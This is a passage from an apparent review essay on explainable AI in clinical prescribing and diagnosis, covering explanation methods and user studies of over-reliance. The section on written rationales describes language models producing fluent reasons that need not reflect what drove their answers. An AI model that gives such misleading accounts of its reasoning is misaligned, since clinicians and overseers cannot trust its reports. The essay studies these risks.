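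Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about disagreements between explanation methods. They saw correct alerts that a patient was about to deteriorate, each with the three main factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors matched it. The clinicians were not much concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. That is sensible if they already know the alert is accurate, but a clinician using the explanation to find out would have two lists that point to different things to check.

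### Global factor weights

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many patients. One method calculates the SHAP weights for every patient in a dataset, drops the minus signs and averages the weights for each factor. Another fits a decision tree or a set of rules that imitates the whole model. The tree or rules are easier to follow than the model, but they can give a different answer for some patients, perhaps including the one the pharmacist is reviewing.

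*Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* uses SHAP to explain a model that predicts a clotting disorder in patients with sepsis. It ranks factors by their average absolute SHAP weight and plots how each factor's weight varies with its value. Platelet counts of 153 or less pushed the model towards predicting the disorder. That number is only the point at which the weight turns positive in this model with this dataset, but a doctor used to seeing cut-offs in guidelines could easily take it for a treatment threshold. The paper warns that SHAP gives no causal explanation that a doctor could act on.

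Global weights are averages, so they don't show how the model scored a particular patient, and a factor that decides the result for a few patients can have a low weight. Suppose the prescription model adds 60 points for a serious drug allergy, enough to put almost any prescription over the limit, but only one prescription in 200 involves such an allergy. The allergy's global weight would be about 0.6, well below the weight of 2 for age. A pharmacist would be wrong to conclude that allergies hardly affect the model's scores, or that the factor with the highest global weight decided a given case.

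### Counterfactuals

The software produces a counterfactual by rerunning the model with different patient values until it finds a change, usually a small one, that alters the recommendation. The result is short, and readers don't need to know about base values or units to use it. Anyone with access to the model can also check that the explanation is faithful, for example by entering a platelet count of 75 and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

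But each counterfactual is only one of many. In the example, the score would also fall from 53 to 50 if the neutrophil count were 3 instead of 1.5, or if the patient were 35 instead of 50. The software has to choose which to display, and the reader may not know there were others. Naiseh points out that the chosen counterfactual can be useless in medicine, since a doctor cannot change a patient's age.

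"With a platelet count of 75 or more, the mark would have been 'confirm'" holds only if everything else about this patient stays the same, but it also looks like a safety limit. If the same patient had an average neutrophil count, the score would be 48, and the tool would mark the prescription "confirm" with a platelet count of 60. A pharmacist who took 75 as the tool's general rule would expect the wrong mark in that case and might think the tool had malfunctioned.

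Changing the number in the record is also different from treating the patient. A platelet transfusion could briefly lift the count above 75 and so change the mark, while leaving the bone marrow as suppressed as before. Waiting a week for the marrow to recover could produce the same count and a much safer patient. If the model has no information about transfusions, its output might be identical in both cases.

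### Similar patients

Example-based explanations show cases from the data behind the model. A prototype is a typical case with the same outcome. An influential example is a training case that strongly affected this prediction, so removing it might have changed the result. The software can also look for a very similar case with a different outcome, which works like a counterfactual but uses a real patient.

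Clinicians need little technical knowledge to use example-based explanations, because they already reason from earlier patients. It is harder to decide what an example is evidence of. Two patients can be similar in age, cancer and drug but differ in kidney function, and the display may not show which similarities the software counted. It may also show one patient whose prescription the tool marked "reject" and leave out nine similar patients whose prescriptions it marked "confirm". Naiseh cites researchers who warn that prototypes (typical examples) lead people to generalise too far, and who suggest also showing cases that fit the model badly.

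A pharmacist also needs to know where the earlier case's outcome came from. If the same tool assigned it, it shows only that the tool is consistent, and the tool may have been wrong both times. If it records what happened to the patient, it is medical evidence, though from a single case.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely a recommendation is to be right. It can be obtained by making many predictions with slightly different versions of the model and seeing how far they agree, as in the histogram of 50 predictions that Lester and colleagues showed to pharmacists checking pills. Using the model's own final output, scaled to look like a probability, takes less computation. Naiseh distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the model from uncertainty that comes from noisy or missing data, but a single percentage does not separate the two. A new blood test might resolve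 uncertainty from the data, but repeating the test will not help if the model has seen few patients like this one.

A confidence score of 60% is useful only if about 60 in every 100 recommendations with that score turn out to be right. Someone has to check this against real results, preferably at the hospital that will use the tool, because models can be far too confident. Even an accurate score doesn't explain the reason for the doubt, so the pharmacist knows the recommendation is worth checking but not where to look for a problem.

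"Reject, 60%" means that the model estimates a 60% chance that "reject" is the right answer. When the only choices are "confirm" and "reject", that is only slightly better than tossing a coin, but readers may judge it as they would an exam mark, as a modest pass. They may also mistake it for the risk to the patient, such as the chance of bleeding.

### Highlighted image regions

When a model analyses a scan, its explanation is often a heatmap, a coloured layer over the areas that most influenced the result. Rainey and colleagues showed radiographers a heatmap of this kind. It is a local explanation that uses parts of the image instead of factors such as age.

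There are two main ways to make a heatmap. One is to cover patches of the image and record how the output changes. LIME does this by replacing each patch with the average of the pixels around it. The other is to use the neural network's internal calculations. Grad-CAM, another common method, calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis would respond to changes in one of the network's late layers. Only a coarse grid of the image remains in that layer, and the result is stretched to fit the picture, so many heatmaps are blurred blobs that do not follow the edges of an organ or a tumour.

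A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. Red over part of the liver could reflect the size of a tumour, its texture or a metal clip left by a surgeon. The colours are also usually relative to the rest of the image, so the most influential area appears red even if no area had much influence. A radiologist who does not know this may mistake red for certainty, or the edge of the red area for the edge of the disease. A model can also base its diagnosis on the right area and still be wrong, so radiologists may be misled if they accept a diagnosis because the heatmap highlights a sensible place.

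Heatmaps can be unfaithful as well. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which researchers used deliberate manipulation to produce almost any heatmap they wanted while barely changing the model's prediction. Such manipulation of a hospital's scans is unlikely, but the result shows that nearly the same prediction can come with very different heatmaps.

### Written rationales

A language model can explain the prescription in a sentence, such as "The platelet count of 60 is too low for safe treatment, so this cycle should be delayed." The pharmacist can read this like a note from a colleague, without needing a chart, unit or base value. The pharmacist can usually assume that a colleague who wrote this note wanted the delay because of the platelet count, but a language model may have recommended it for some other reason.

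Language models generate text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before. If the model gives its answer before its rationale, the word "reject" is already in the text when it starts the rationale. It will tend to produce a good reason for "reject" whether or not that reason influenced the answer. The real influence might have been a nurse's comment elsewhere in the record that the patient seemed unwell. If the answer had been "confirm", the model could have produced an equally fluent reason for that.

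Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model continues from it, but it may omit other factors that mattered. In other tools, a statistical model makes the recommendation and a language model writes the rationale afterwards. If the language model is given only the patient's record, it has no information about how the statistical model reached its result. If it is also given the SHAP weights, it can report them faithfully, but it may add a "because" that turns them into causal claims.

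SHAP weights must at least add up to the model's output, but a written rationale has no such constraint, so a reader has to test it in other ways. For the prescription, the reader could change only the platelet count, to 200, and run the model again. If the mark is still "reject", the low platelet count was not needed for that answer, even if the rationale gave it as the reason. A pharmacist with a queue of prescriptions is unlikely to have the time or the access to do this.

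An unfaithful rationale, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its advice, can still help. The pharmacist can look up whether the count really is 60 and judge whether that is too low for this drug. If the argument is sound, the advice may well be good. But a sound argument doesn't prove that the model reasons soundly, so it doesn't justify trusting the model more on the next prescription.

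### Do readers understand what they see?

People may also feel they understand text better than charts when they don't. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The participants read about invented patients and saw each patient's risk of stomach or gullet cancer, calculated by QCancer, a British risk tool.

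SHAP charts explained some of the predictions, and a simpler method called Occlusion-1 explained the others. Occlusion-1 sets one factor to a healthy baseline value, keeps the other factors fixed, and records how much the predicted risk changes. Half of the participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a chart and half as a list of sentences.

Occlusion is easy to describe, but its numbers can mislead. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the explanation, her difficulty in swallowing had raised it by 30.8 percentage points, her age by 28.7 and her indigestion by 22.1. Together with the other three factors listed, these add up to about 108 points, over three times the risk. Each figure is correct, but the total exceeds the risk because the factors reinforce each other, so removing any one of them removes much of the risk. A reader who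 took the figures for shares of the risk, as in a SHAP chart, could not make sense of them.

Rago and colleagues asked participants how well they understood each explanation, and also tested their understanding by asking which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. The percentages in the last two rows below are converted from the study's reported odds.

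| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (0–10), SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Self-rated understanding, occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Self-rated understanding, occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Chose the right definition, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right definition, occlusion (chart or text) | 24% | 39% |

Both groups felt they understood the occlusion explanations (charts and text combined) significantly better than the SHAP charts. When Rago and colleagues compared each occlusion format with the SHAP chart separately, only the text had a significant advantage in both groups. On the test, only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for occlusion, though their scores for occlusion and SHAP did not differ significantly. Yet every explanation had come with a short description of what the percentages meant, on the page just before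 the question. Most participants could name the most important factor (72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four right), but they mostly could not identify what its percentage meant.

The four definitions were worded abstractly, and Rago and colleagues accept that the test may have been too hard. They also included no text version of SHAP, because they saw no way to write one that was both accurate and readable, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of the format. It measured understanding and trust, but participants did not have to decide whether to follow a prediction, so it did not measure acceptance or whether anyone would notice an error.

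*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how readily clinicians accepted a system's advice. In it, 63 practising surgeons and physicians made preoperative decisions about ordering blood products before and after seeing the advice, which came as a bare result, with a SHAP plot, or with a clinical explanation. They accepted it most readily with the clinical explanation, and those who accepted more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system more usable. The study did not test whether they understood the explanations or could detect wrong advice, so acceptance may have risen because the clinical explanation gave them better grounds for judging the advice, or simply because it was more persuasive.

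## What went wrong when doctors and pharmacists used explanations that were new to them?

Someone who misreads an explanation may still make the right decision, so comprehension tests cannot measure how much harm misreading does. To measure that, researchers have to watch people make decisions about patients using advice that is sometimes wrong. Two British studies by Naiseh and colleagues did this with a mock-up of the prescription tool, and the proposal to give clinicians tutorials comes from these studies. In one, 41 doctors and pharmacists accepted or rejected the tool's recommendations. In the other, 16 did the same while thinking aloud.

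### Ten patients each

Naiseh and colleagues published the experiment in 2023, and the figures below come from Naiseh's thesis. The participants were 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists from three British organisations, all of whom had screened prescriptions before. Each reviewed ten invented patients in 15 to 20 minutes. For every patient, the screen showed a profile, the tool's recommendation and usually an explanation, which was a set of local weights, a set of global weights, a counterfactual or a similar patient. Participants saw each type of explanation twice, once with a right recommendation and once with a wrong one. They also saw one right and one wrong recommendation with no explanation. Together they made 410 decisions, 205 of them about wrong recommendations.

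Naiseh paired explanation types with patients at random, so no type could do well merely because it came with easy cases. The order was also random, except that the first recommendation was always right, so that participants would not lose trust in the tool at the outset.

No AI model produced the advice. Naiseh wrote the cases with a cancer specialist and aimed for difficult ones. A sample case in the thesis describes a 74-year-old woman whose breast cancer has spread to her lungs and bones. She takes the drug palbociclib for three weeks out of every four, provided her neutrophil count is high enough at the start of each cycle. Before the second cycle the count is 0.6, which is too low, so treatment is delayed a week. Before the third cycle it is 0.6 again. Because this is the second delay, the dose should also be reduced from 125 mg to 100 mg. A checker who looked only at the latest blood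 test could easily miss the dose reduction.

### Which explanations seemed understandable?

After each decision, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they could understand how the system behaved, that they could rely on it, and that it had sound knowledge about this recommendation. The table gives the averages.

| Explanation | Understandable | Reliable | Technically competent |
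|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.65 | 2.89 |
| Global weights | 2.15 | 2.54 | 2.81 |
| Local weights | 2.36 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Similar patient | 3.38 | 2.81 | 2.89 |
| Counterfactual | 3.65 | 2.95 | 3.46 |

Participants found counterfactuals and similar patients far easier to understand than factor weights, which they rated only slightly above no explanation. This is unsurprising, since factor weights require more technical knowledge.

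Understanding an explanation did not necessarily make the tool seem better. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly between explanation types, and only counterfactuals raised ratings of its technical competence. One participant liked explanations that showed similar patients because clinicians reason that way themselves, but said they were "not a proper explanation" because they did not connect the current patient's details to the recommendation.

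It is not entirely clear what the ratings measured. The thesis's main text describes them as ratings of "the AI", but the questionnaire in its appendix refers to "the explanation". If participants saw the appendix wording, they had to rate an explanation even when the tool gave none, and the score of 1.99 would mean very little. The comparison between the four explanation types would still hold.

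### Separating right advice from wrong

Naiseh reports that participants accepted an average of 50% of recommendations (agreement) without an explanation and about 70% with one. The average share of decisions they got right (performance) rose from about 60% to between 71% and 73%, depending on the type of explanation. Both increases were statistically significant.

Agreement lumps together the acceptance of good and bad advice. But half of the recommendations were right, so one can work out the two acceptance rates from the two averages. Let R be the share of right recommendations that participants accepted and W the share of wrong ones. A decision is correct if it accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so:

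Agreement = (R + W) ÷ 2

Performance = (R + 1 − W) ÷ 2

Adding the two equations gives R, and subtracting them gives W:

R = agreement + performance − 0.5

W = agreement − performance + 0.5

Without an explanation, R is 0.500 + 0.598 − 0.5 = 0.598, and W is 0.500 − 0.598 + 0.5 = 0.402. The same calculation gives the table's values for the other types.

| Explanation | Agreement | Performance | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
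|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.598 | 60% | 40% |
| Local weights | 0.695 | 0.707 | 90% | 49% |
| Global weights | 0.707 | 0.720 | 93% | 49% |
| Similar patient | 0.683 | 0.720 | 90% | 46% |
| Counterfactual | 0.695 | 0.732 | 93% | 46% |

With counterfactuals, for example, 38 of the 41 participants accepted the right recommendation and 19 accepted the wrong one. The over-reliance rate, shown in the last column, rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when participants had an explanation. The under-reliance rate changed much more, falling from 40% to between 7% and 10%.

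### Did the explanations cause over-reliance?

Naiseh suggests that participants relied on the tool too much, because they agreed with it more often whenever it gave an explanation. Others have repeated this. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a review of ten studies by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), says that the experiment identified a potential for over-reliance. *Clinical decision support*, YangLu's entry in an online library of use cases at King's College London, reaches the same conclusion.

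The higher agreement with explained advice mostly reflects a fall in under-reliance rather than a rise in over-reliance. Across the four explanation types, participants saw 164 right and 164 wrong recommendations with explanations, and accepted 150 of the right ones and 78 of the wrong ones. At the acceptance rates for unexplained advice, they would have accepted about 98 and 66. They therefore accepted about 64 more recommendations than expected, and 52 of those were right.

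Naiseh also tested the wrong recommendations separately and found no significant difference between the five conditions (p = 0.231). If explanations had no effect on the acceptance of wrong advice, differences at least this large would still appear in about 23% of such experiments. The result doesn't rule out an effect, because only 41 people answered in each condition and the difference between any two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points. An explanation could reduce the acceptance of wrong advice by as much as 14 points or increase it by nearly 30.

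In the same test, participants became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they were given explanations. The gap between the acceptance rates for the two grew from about 20 percentage points to 44. The thesis concludes that explanations did not help participants recognise wrong recommendations, and participants did reject no more of these than before. But the explanations did more than make participants generally compliant. Participants rejected 40% of right recommendations without an explanation and only about 9% with one, so explanations reversed roughly four in five of those rejections. If explanations had also reversed four in five rejections of wrong recommendations, participants would have accepted about 87% of the wrong recommendations, rather than the 48% they did accept.

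It is still worrying that experienced staff accepted 48% of the tool's wrong recommendations about chemotherapy. They always saw the recommendation before deciding, so we cannot tell how many of these mistakes they would have made without it. The thesis also doesn't separate wrong "confirm" recommendations from wrong "reject" ones. Accepting a wrong "confirm" could give a patient an unsafe dose, while accepting a wrong "reject" would delay a treatment the patient could safely have had.

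It is hard to explain why performance improved at all. Global weights contain almost no information about whether the model is right about a particular patient, and participants rated them barely more understandable than no explanation. Yet participants did about as well with global weights as with counterfactuals, getting 59 and 60 of 82 decisions right. They got 58 of 82 right with local weights and 59 with similar patients.

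Explanations of any kind may have prompted participants to return to the patient's record, where they found what they needed, or participants may have happened to answer unusually poorly when recommendations had no explanation. In either case, the two explanation types that participants struggled to understand did not noticeably harm their decisions. This casts some doubt on the idea that clinicians make mistakes because they cannot read factor weights, although 82 decisions per type are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

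### Problems with the statistics

The results should be read with some caution because the thesis contains statistical errors. Naiseh compared the ratings with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests for differences between conditions when the same people take part in all of them. With five conditions and 41 people, the test's second degrees-of-freedom value (a count of the independent information available) should be 4 × 40 = 160. The thesis reports 324, which is 4 × 81. Naiseh seems to have treated the 82 answers in each condition as coming from 82 people, when 41 people had each answered twice.

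Two answers from the same pharmacist tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers from two different pharmacists. Ignoring this makes false significant results more likely. The differences in understandability are so large that they would almost certainly remain significant in a correct test. The advantage of counterfactuals in technical competence is less certain. The test on wrong advice should not have this problem, since each participant saw only one wrong recommendation of each type.

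Another figure in the thesis, a standard deviation of 0.793 for performance without explanations, is impossible. Each decision scores 0 or 1, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5. The average of 0.598 implies a standard deviation of about 0.493, so the 7 is probably a typo for a 4.

The averages for the unexplained recommendations are slightly inconsistent. They imply that 24.5 people accepted the right advice and 16.5 accepted the wrong advice, while the figures for the other four types all convert to whole numbers of people. One of the averages may be off by a single answer, and correcting it would change the acceptance rates of 60% and 40% by about one percentage point.

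A table in the appendix lists confidence scores as the fifth type of explanation, whereas the fifth condition in the main text is no explanation. The table may well belong to the study with 16 participants, since that study did use confidence scores and the appendix's mock-ups include a screen without an explanation. If it doesn't, the baseline was a confidence score, and every comparison with "no explanation" is really a comparison with confidence scores.

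Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or moderate to high in all ten studies they reviewed, including both of Naiseh's.

### Why participants skipped explanations

Naiseh attributes the acceptance of wrong advice to fast, automatic thinking. In interviews after the experiment, many participants said they had skipped explanations they could not interpret, but the experiment recorded only decisions and ratings, so it could not show how often this happened. Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues studied this directly in *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust* (2021). They asked 16 practitioners from three British hospitals to think aloud while screening ten prescriptions each, then interviewed them. The tool showed each of the experiment's four explanation types, as well as confidence scores, once with correct advice and once with wrong advice.

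The researchers told participants only that the study was about how practitioners use AI tools and that the tool could explain its recommendations. They did not reveal their interest in the explanations until the end, so that participants would not read more carefully than usual. Even so, participants who had to talk for an hour in front of a researcher probably read more carefully than they would with a queue of prescriptions waiting.

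The researchers classified each of the 160 encounters with an explanation as applying, skipping or misapplying it. Participants applied the explanation in only 46% of encounters (about 74) and skipped or misapplied it in the rest. Skipping included glancing at an explanation without reading it thoroughly. *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021), a second account of the study, reports that one participant could not later remember the global weights she had skipped, while another recalled the gist of two explanations despite skipping both.

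The researchers identified five reasons participants skipped explanations, the first of which was lack of curiosity. One participant admitted having little interest in the explanation because it seemed unlikely to add anything new. Participants also tended to fall silent when an explanation listed many factors.

Some participants saw the explanation as an obstacle to finishing the task. One enjoyed the session but doubted that the tool would work in practice, because doctors and pharmacists are too busy to check every decision against an explanation.

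Others found the explanations redundant. One participant said the average pharmacist doesn't need to see every factor, because some are "just simple rules". Another objected to a counterfactual stating that the recommendation would have changed if the patient had been 29, because they thought everyone already knew that.

Complex explanations also put participants off, and they judged complexity mostly by length. One participant ignored the global weights, saying "I won't bother digging what does that mean", but read a counterfactual, which was shorter. Another usually looked at only the first three or four values.

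The last reason was that explanations did not fit clinical work. One participant called it irrational to be told that the prescription would have gone through if the patient were 50. They wanted the explanation to mention a blood test or something else a clinician could act on.

Few of these participants were confused about what the explanation meant. The one who objected to the counterfactual about a patient aged 50 understood it but found it useless. Skipping an explanation can be sensible when it repeats what a pharmacist already knows. But it is also risky, because nobody can tell in advance which explanation would have exposed a wrong recommendation.

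### How participants misapplied explanations

Naiseh and colleagues also describe five problems that arose when participants read the explanations but did not use them well. Misinterpretation is the problem most closely related to unfamiliarity. One participant, on seeing global weights in which blood tests ranked highest, asked, "so shall we screen all prescriptions only on blood results?", and concluded that the tool was biased. But a high average weight doesn't mean that the model ignores other factors or that pharmacists should ignore them.

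Another participant said that "44% certainty in a diagnosis is a good value". The tool had only two options, so if it was 44% certain of one, the other was more likely to be right. The participant may have been thinking of a list of possible diseases, where 44% for one disease can be strong evidence. Naiseh and colleagues observe that people used what they already knew to interpret the displays, and this could be an example. This is also the mistake that could most obviously lead to over-reliance, because the user takes a warning as reassurance.

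The researchers also count mistrust as a misapplication. One participant wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had checked the explanation. Another wanted to know which hospitals its data came from, and said the answer could completely change their opinion of it. It seems harsh to call these errors. A model trained at one hospital may do worse at another, so a careful user ought to ask, and the tool did not provide this information.

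Some participants used the explanations to confirm their first impression. One pharmacist, shown similar patients as an explanation, said they would look for examples they had already encountered. Someone who does this is unlikely to find out if their first impression was wrong.

Others overestimated how much they had understood. One said they could predict how the AI worked after the explanations in the first two cases, and another was confident they could describe how it worked, but neither could answer detailed questions afterwards. The tool was a mock-up with invented cases, so there was no model whose behaviour anyone could have learned to predict. Members of the public in Rago and colleagues' study were similarly unaware of how little they had understood.

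Finally, participants formed habits. They paid less attention to the details as the session went on, and one dismissed an explanation because it looked like the previous one. This happened within ten cases, which a pharmacist who uses such a tool every day would see in a morning.

Naiseh and colleagues counted a problem only if it occurred with every type of explanation and in every scenario. This guards against blaming users for one bad display, but it also means that the study cannot show whether, for example, global weights cause more misreading than counterfactuals. The researchers observed people skipping and misapplying explanations, and they describe these errors as the main source of miscalibrated trust. However, they do not report how many of the 160 decisions were wrong, or whether wrong decisions were more common after these errors, so it is unclear how often the errors changed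 a decision.

One author did most of the sorting, and the others reviewed it. It is also unclear who took part, because the first account lists 4 doctors and 12 pharmacists and the second lists 8 of each.

### Where the tutorial proposal came from

Sixteen of the 41 people in the experiment gave interviews after making their decisions. The factor weights puzzled several of them. One asked what it meant for a patient's age to have "35% influence" on the decision, and how to apply that to the patient. Another saw tumour size ranked highest in the local weights and concluded that it would settle most decisions, although local weights describe only one decision. A third participant, P3 in the thesis, said, "I think a tutorial on how to use these explanations would be beneficial."

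Naiseh inferred from comments like these that participants were unfamiliar with the explanations, and that unfamiliarity could lower trust and lead to mistakes. The thesis recommends introducing users to the explanations through tutorials or examples of use. This recommendation builds on a study by Cai and colleagues, who used onboarding to teach medical staff what an AI system could and could not do. Naiseh wanted onboarding to cover the explanations as well. The think-aloud article similarly suggests video tutorials or a list of frequently asked questions.

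The inference is plausible, but nobody measured unfamiliarity. The screening survey in the thesis covered age, gender, years of practice, experience with prescription screening and general attitudes to AI, but not whether people had ever seen a factor weight or a counterfactual. Naiseh therefore could not check whether people who had seen them before made fewer mistakes.

Naiseh mentions that participants misinterpreted the explanations even though they had received a presentation and examples before the study. The presentation may have been too short, or participants may have needed practice and feedback. The displays may also have been at fault. A pharmacist who asks what "35% influence" means might need either a lesson or a better label. The experiment had no group that went without the presentation, so it cannot show whether the presentation helped.

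Besides guidance, the interviewees wanted less to read, evidence that the data were up to date, control over what counted as a similar patient, and a way to ask follow-up questions. One wanted to be sure that the system covered newly approved treatments. Users could learn from a tutorial that such questions matter, but not get answers to them if the tool lacked the information.

In the second account of the think-aloud study, Naiseh and colleagues are more definite about the cause. They attribute misinterpretation, mistrust and the search for confirmation to a lack of familiarity and knowledge, and recommend teaching people to interpret explanations before they use them. But people also search for confirmation in material they know very well, and two of the other problems seem to come from feeling too familiar with the explanations. The participants who thought they understood the tool after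 two cases, and the one who stopped reading because the explanation looked like the last, did not feel confused. A short tutorial might correct them, or it might make them more confident without making them more careful.

The interviews from the experiment add little independent support for the tutorial proposal, because the experiment and the think-aloud study seem to share some evidence and perhaps some participants. Several quotations that the thesis lists for the think-aloud study also appear in its account of the experiment's interviews, under the same participant numbers.

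*Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites the experiment as finding that practitioners would like more guidance on how to interpret explanations. Some of them did say this, but neither study compared people who had taken a tutorial with people who had not, so neither shows whether guidance improves decisions. Naiseh and colleagues later held design sessions with eight more doctors, and in 2024 Naiseh and four co-authors published a framework for designing the explanation displays themselves.

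## Would clinicians who understood the explanations catch more errors?

The proposal to teach clinicians to read explanations assumes that they accept wrong advice because they misread the explanations. The experiment with 41 doctors and pharmacists gave some reason to doubt this, since they did about as well with the explanations they found hard as with those they found easy. If clinicians miss errors for some other reason, a tutorial could teach them to read the explanations perfectly without changing their decisions.

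### Four ways to miss an error

Suppose the prescription tool labels a full dose "confirm" for a patient whose kidneys failed this week. The latest kidney test in the record is from last month, so the model treats the kidneys as healthy. A chart of factor weights beside the label includes a bar marked "kidney function −8". The pharmacist accepts the recommendation.

The pharmacist may not have understood the chart. Someone who knew that −8 meant the model had treated the patient's kidney function as favourable might have remembered a colleague mentioning dialysis. The tutorial proposal depends on this explanation, the comprehension account.

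Another possibility, the persuasion account, is that the pharmacist took the mere presence of a chart as a sign that the tool was competent. This is often a sensible inference with colleagues, since someone who can give reasons has usually thought about the case. But software can attach a chart or a fluent paragraph to any recommendation, right or wrong.

According to the effort account, the pharmacist could have read the chart but didn't because thirty more prescriptions were waiting. Reading it takes time with every patient and helps only with the few for whom the tool is wrong.

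A final possibility, the missing-evidence account, is that the chart contained nothing that would expose the error. If it displayed only the three largest weights and kidney function came fifth, even a clinician who understood the chart perfectly would have learned nothing about the kidneys from it.

All four can be true at once, even of the same pharmacist, but they lead to different expectations of a tutorial.

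| Account | What to expect from a tutorial on reading explanations |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Users reject more wrong advice and still accept right advice |
| Persuasion | Little change, or more over-reliance if the display now seems more credible; a warning that wrong advice also comes with good explanations might help |
| Effort | A benefit only if reading becomes quicker or users see that it pays, and a smaller one under a heavy workload |
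| Missing evidence | No help in finding the error in the explanation, though users could learn what it leaves out and where else to look |

### Explanations in plain medical language

If clinicians miss AI errors mainly because they don't understand the explanations, then explanations they can easily read should help them catch more. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years 15 prescribing questions each, with one right answer among five drugs. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely each seemed to be right, saw the AI's advice, and divided the points again. The advice came from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which was right 73.4% of the time. The students had scored 61.7% on a separate set of questions without AI.

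About half of the students received only the AI's recommendation, and the others also received a written explanation. One question concerned a 68-year-old man with an earlier heart attack, slightly raised cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another type of blood fat. The AI recommended atorvastatin over fenofibrate, explaining that atorvastatin is a first-line drug for very high-risk patients and that fenofibrate could be added later. A medical student can understand this explanation, but judging it requires knowing how high triglycerides must be before treating them takes priority, which the explanation did not include.

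The table gives the average share of points that students put on the right drug after seeing the advice.

| AI advice | Student's first choice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | All | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Students who had first chosen the right drug lost the most accuracy. They knew enough to reject the wrong advice, but the explanation made them less likely to do so. Even without an explanation, they left only 35.7% of their points on the right drug after seeing the wrong recommendation, so the recommendation alone caused most of the loss.

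Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. If a student first gives the recommended drug a probability p, and the AI is right with probability a, Bayes' rule gives the probability the student should end with:

Final probability = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) ÷ 4]

The 4 is there because a wrong AI is assumed to be equally likely to pick any of the four other drugs. A student who starts at 30% and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should end at about 82%. One who goes to 85% is acting as if the AI were right about 77% of the time. (The paper puts this last figure at 85%, which does not follow from its formula.)

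Students who saw explanations acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues stress that 88.2% is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. Students who saw only the recommendation showed most of that excess too, acting as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong.

These results support the persuasion account over the comprehension account. They also count against the simplest effort account, in which students skip the explanations. Students had reason to try, since they earned more for better answers and the researchers gave money to patients with a fatal nerve disease according to the students' performance. Students who skipped an explanation also would not have been swayed by it. The explanations may still have lacked the evidence needed to spot errors. Khanna and colleagues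 assume in their model that explanations are equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong. If so, even an attentive reader could not have used them to tell which advice was wrong.

Some students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that this made explanations more harmful, because explanations of wrong advice lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points and the other students' by 3.1. The evidence for a difference is weak, since the 3.5-point gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Students who saw probabilities still did better on wrong advice than those who did not, scoring 11.6% against 7.3% when the advice was explained. This may be because the AI's second choice was sometimes the right drug.

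### When does the gain outweigh the harm?

Whether explanations raise accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. The following is the present author's own calculation from Khanna and colleagues' figures:

Net effect at 73% accuracy = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

Break-even accuracy = 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9) = 44%

The first result is consistent with the net effect that Khanna and colleagues report. On these figures, explanations would do more good than harm if the AI is right more than 44% of the time, and the net gain would be about 5.2 points if it is right 90% of the time.

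The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same as accuracy changes, which is doubtful. People who use a system that is nearly always right may check it less, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. The calculation also gives gains and losses equal weight. If losing a right answer to bad advice did 3.5 times as much harm as gaining one did good, the benefit at 73% accuracy would disappear.

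The inputs are also somewhat uncertain, because another version of the paper, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same 257 students. With those figures, the net gain at 73% accuracy would be 1.9 points and the break-even accuracy would be 52%.

On either set of figures, a hospital could reasonably want the explanations because they could help users accept correct advice they might otherwise reject, but it would need another way to catch wrong advice.

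### Text against heatmaps

The experiment with 257 students used only written explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations that are harder to read would have done better or worse. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text with heatmaps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which an AI system had suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the suggestion was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a heatmap as well, 20 with a written explanation as well, and 20 with all three. They believed they were using four different AI systems.

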